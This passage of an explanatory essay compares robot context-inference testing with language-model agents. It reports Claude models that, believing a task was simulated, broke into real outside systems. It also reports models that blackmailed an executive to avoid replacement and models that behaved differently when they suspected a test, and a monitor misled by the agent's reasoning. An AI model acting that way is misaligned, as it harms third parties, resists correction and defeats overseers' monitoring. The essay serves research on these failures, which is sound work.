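On a real robot, GRAM completed all 15 difficult trials, which involved a 9-kilogram load, a slippery surface or a ramp onto foam. The always-cautious policy completed 12, and the inferred-context policy completed 2. Many of the inferred-context policy's failures came as the robot first stepped onto the foam or the slippery surface, the kind of failure test 6 is meant to detect. The always-cautious policy failed when its wide gait got the robot stuck.

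A fallback is less useful if the designer can train the agent on the conditions it will face. When Queeney and colleagues included loads of up to 9 kilograms in training, the inferred-context policy did best at 9 kilograms and the always-cautious policy was too conservative.

### A test report for the floor robot

The report below covers three policies for the invented floor example. Half of all floors are wet, and the sensor correctly labels each reading as 95% or 65% accurate. The plug-in policy ignores these labels, while the belief policy walks fast only after a "dry" reading labelled 95% accurate. A policy given the true context would average 7.

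In tests 4 and 6, the robot makes ten crossings in a row. It takes a new reading before each one and uses only that reading. Test 5 adds polished floors, which are as slippery as wet ones but look dry to the sensor.

| Test | Always slow | Plug-in | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal conditions | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. 10% of readings reversed | 4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 2. 20% of readings reversed | 4 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
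| 3. Reading taken from another crossing | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 4. First reading kept for all ten crossings | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5. 5% of floors polished | 4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 5. 10% of floors polished | 4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 6. Average after a dry floor turns wet | 4 | −2.8 | 3.2 |
| 7. False 95% "dry" reading on 10% of crossings, all on wet floors | 4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Crossings that lose 30 points | 0% | 10% | 1.25% |
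| Average of the worst 5% of crossings | 4 | −30 | −4.5 |

The plug-in policy fails test 1, because the robot would do better without its sensor. The belief policy passes, and test 3 confirms that it uses the readings. In test 6 it reacts to the new floor at the next reading. In test 7, an attacker who chooses which readings to reverse does much more harm than reversing the same number at random, because the attacker can target the more harmful mistake.

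In test 4, keeping the first reading doesn't lower the mean, which shows that the robot gains nothing from having several readings of the same floor. If their errors are independent, three 65% "dry" readings in a row reduce the probability of a wet floor to 13.5%, low enough to walk fast. Combining readings would help, but it would also slow the response to a change, so the designer would have to repeat test 6. Keeping one reading also groups the mistakes together, which the mean doesn't show. The plug-in policy then has a 10% chance of losing 30 points on all ten crossings.

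These figures are exact because the example's probabilities are known, but a real test would need many crossings to estimate them. Even in 100 crossings, the belief policy has a 28% chance of never making its worst mistake, and its 1-point lead over walking slowly is only about twice the standard error.

The operator should reject the plug-in policy and use the belief policy only if fewer than about 6% of floors are polished, nobody can tamper with the sensor, and losing 30 points once in every 80 crossings is acceptable. The operator should also record how each fast crossing ends. About 5% can be expected to go wrong, and if the rate approaches 15%, the robot should go back to walking slowly. If any of these conditions can't be met, it should walk slowly from the start.

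## Judging language-model agents that infer their own situation

A language model that works as an agent receives instructions and results as text, writes some reasoning, and acts, for example by running a command or sending an email. The right action can depend on a fact that the text leaves open, such as whether a computer system is real or simulated, whether the agent has permission to use it, or whether the user is a child. Such facts are contexts, like a floor's friction. A language model usually has no separate estimator for them. The same network infers the context and chooses the action, so a tester can't simply read the estimate or replace it. The written reasoning is another output of the network, not the estimate itself, and it may not match whatever determined the action.

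### Four incidents on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Each model was doing a security exercise that involved attacking a fictional company's machine to find a secret. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

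| Model | What happened | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | Part of a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
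| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an unrelated organisation's system after failing to abort the exercise | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic took the results from a Mythos 5 run and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly took new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only about 1% of its actions. The research model spent a long stretch testing whether its internet was real. It classed 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy classed 66% as real.

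These gaps overstate the bias somewhat, because the separate copies hadn't seen the operator's assurance that everything was simulated. An agent has good reason to start from what its operator tells it. But suppose the assurance makes a simulation 99% likely. Four independent observations, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should reduce that probability to 28%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

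An agent can hold on to the wrong context by imagining a simulation that would produce the same observations as the real internet. No evidence can then count against the simulation, so the agent has to decide by weighing the stakes. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 point and attacking a real company loses 1,000, going ahead makes sense only when the chance that the company is real is below about 0.1%. During a replay of the run, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. Like the plug-in policy on the invented floor, it treated a small risk of a very harmful mistake as no risk.

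### Changing the evidence

To find out what drove the behaviour, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, adding signs that the system was real increased how often it said the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from publishing by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

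Correcting the stated context therefore wasn't enough to correct the action. Opus 4.7's reasoning already described the company as real, so more evidence of this made little difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference.

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
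| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. A test that varied only whether the setting looked real would have missed the context that affected this model's behaviour.

The research model's behaviour depended more directly on the content of its reasoning. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had originally recognised that a company was real and stopped. The model stopped again within ten turns in 5.5% of replays. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, it stopped every time. It never stopped when the opening statement described the setting as simulated, and it stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral opening. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to overwriting the model's estimate of whether its setting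 is real, although the inserted sentence also becomes part of the text that the model continues.

An agent's own earlier text can also keep a wrong context in place. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at different points in the run, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world effects peaked at about 88%, soon after the model had committed to the plan. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, though the model had seen no new evidence that the internet wasn't real. In another test, the researchers reminded the model that only systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model counts its own actions as evidence. The replays don't show that this is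 the mechanism, because a simple tendency to continue would produce much the same results.

### What the company concluded, and how far the case reaches

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models had called their targets simulated. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now blames the configuration error and two faults in the models: reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue, and recklessness in pursuing it. It found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the exercise. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low",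 citing uncertainty after such incidents.

The case shows that an agent can act for hours on a wrong context supplied by its operator, despite strong evidence against it. It can't show how often this happens, because the four incidents comprise only seven runs, which Anthropic selected for the harm they caused. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious, but few of those runs would have combined an offensive task, a false assurance and an open connection.

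The replays are better evidence about causes, because the researchers chose what to change. But they begin partway through a run, often with harmful behaviour already under way. Other language models also produced some of the simulated results and graded the outcomes. Anthropic, the developer, did the analysis itself, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access for a separate investigation.

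### When a model says it is being tested

An earlier experiment found the opposite link between the stated context and harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In 500 runs of this scenario, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting.

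| What the model said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

This is a correlation, because the runs are grouped by what the model stated in them, and something else could have influenced both the statement and the action. For example, a closer analysis of the emails might have led the model both to recognise how contrived the story was and to reason more carefully about the ethics. Anthropic cautions that stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

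The researchers added the instruction to work out the setting, so runs with and without it can be compared. Without the instruction, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when its only motive was to avoid replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. With it, the overall rate was at most 30%, even counting every run without a verdict as blackmail. Asking the model to consider whether it was being tested therefore seems to have reduced blackmail considerably, whatever it concluded.

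The security exercises suggest the opposite. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. The tasks and models differ, but "test" can also mean either that someone is watching and grading, so good behaviour is rewarded, or that nothing is real, so harmful actions have no victims. Asking only whether a situation is a test or real does not distinguish between these two meanings.

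A model's answers are also a weak guide to what its network represents. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open models for an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. At the best layer of each network, the signal ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. They then gave the models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the rank correlation between the internal signal and such signs stayed below 0.19. The correlation may be low partly because all 1,000 prompts came from one test, so their context varied little.

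Closed models can also recognise evaluations much more often than they mention them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Sorting runs by whether the model mentions being evaluated would misclassify most of the runs it could have recognised as evaluations.

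### Changing the internal signal

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by altering the signal themselves while keeping the task the same. Any consistent change in behaviour must then come from the alteration. This method is closer to injecting a known error into a robot's context estimate.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed how often open models mention a possible test, using three models. They collected passages of reasoning that mentioned a test and passages that didn't, then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart, which it did with 93 to 95% accuracy. The classifier gave them a direction in the network that corresponds to mentioning a test. They added a small multiple of this direction to the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with it,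 or subtracted it from them. In QwQ, one of the three models, adding it raised the share of answers that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.8%.

They then gave each model 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging a university transcript with a document tool. One request in each pair named a real institution and the other an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models used the tool.

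| Model and institution | Signal lowered | Unchanged | Signal raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen, invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

Raising the test-awareness signal made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more willing to carry out harmful requests, as if nothing were at stake. Lowering it made Qwen3 about twice as willing, which suggests that the possibility of a test had been holding it back. A tester therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that models always behave better when they detect a test. When the models only had to write harmful text, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often they did it.

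*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the test-awareness signal in Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, reduced its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Lowering the signal had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence that test awareness did not affect the original rate, because words suggesting such awareness appeared in just 0.8% of the unaltered answers, so there was little to remove.

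These edits are less precise than error injection. A tester can make a robot's friction estimate wrong by exactly 0.1 and change nothing else, but an edit to a network's weights can't be measured in such units and may affect other behaviour, such as the tendency to refuse. Qwen3 became more compliant after edits in either direction, though the rise from 20.1% to 22.2% is only about three requests. Comparing each edit with random edits of the same size would help to separate damage to the network from a change in its inferred context. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in one open model, edits meant to increase flattery raised apparent test awareness about as much as edits meant to increase scheming. A rise in test awareness therefore doesn't show what an edit changed inside the network.

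Changing the prompt is simpler than editing a model's internal activity and can have a stronger effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to print a marker when it detects an evaluation. Adding a line that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to near zero on every dataset, and prompts worked better than internal edits. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

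### Guessing who the user is

Models also adapt their answers to users they know little about. *IP-Dialog* (2025) divides this into inferring the relevant user attribute from earlier conversation and then using it in the answer. A tester can separate the two steps by comparing the model's answers when it is told the attribute with its answers when it has to infer it.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) makes this comparison for models that accept speech, measuring whether they prefer answers suited to the speaker. When a text prompt stated that the user was a child, nearly all the models adapted easily, but adapting to adults remained hard. With the age unstated, the researchers compared speech, in which the voice carried information about age, with text, which carried none. Speech raised accuracy by 61.1 points on average for children and lowered it by 47.2 for adults.

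A model that preferred child-friendly answers whenever it heard speech would gain with children and lose equally with adults, so the result for children alone can't show that the model inferred who was speaking from the voice. If every answer suits either children or adults, a general shift of about 54 points towards child-friendly answers, plus about 7 points of real adaptation to the speaker, would produce both figures. The paper likewise suggests that training on speech favours a conversational style that happens to suit children. As a result, adults more often get an answer suited to a child.

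A model can also misjudge a person by relying on a prior about their group. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models had to work out users' preferences from long conversation histories. They were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against one. Users who differ from their group therefore get the least accurate personalisation, even when the history contains evidence of their preferences. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the models had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own.

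Some questions don't need the attribute. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an answer to a basic finance question that mentioned the user's background as a retired police officer. That background didn't affect which answer was best, so using it could only add a chance of error. When an attribute does matter, a chatbot can ask the user about it, unlike a walking robot.

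### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

The robot experiments depend on someone having listed the possible contexts. For a language-model agent, "real" can mean that the machines are real, that the people are real, that actions have consequences, or that nobody is grading the result. These can vary separately. Opus 4.7 was right about the machines but wrong about permission. A tester has to choose which facts to vary and may leave out the one that matters.

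The task can also reveal the context. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect it is being tested from the task alone. More realistic files and websites wouldn't remove that clue.

Retraining a language model on its known errors is also harder. A-RMA could retrain a robot's policy on wrong estimates because the simulator supplied the true friction and a fall in simulation harmed nobody. A language model's training environments are mostly simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" is usually right. Anthropic suspects that this makes its models lean towards that conclusion when they are uncertain. Developers can't balance the training data by letting models attack real companies. If they build a convincing fake instead, a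 model that recognises it as fake is correct, so they have no error to train on. A teacher that knows the true setting, as in self-distillation, wouldn't help a model that can't distinguish real settings from simulated ones.

Developers can instead train behaviour that is acceptable whichever context is true. Abdelnabi and Salem argue that a model should respond to harmful requests consistently, whether or not they look like tests. Anthropic trains models on tasks that it has made impossible and rewards them only for accepting failure. When it scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and a version with more of this training averaged 2.8. This approach resembles the cautious fallback policies in robotics, except that the agent still has to know what it has permission to do, since the purpose of the exercise was to attack the assigned machine.

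Consistent behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a model will behave consistently elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that behave differently under evaluation because they are brittle from models that do so because they pursue different objectives in different settings. Both kinds look the same within the evaluation. Researchers who work with walking robots rarely have to consider the second kind.

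A monitor that runs during operation can also repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.
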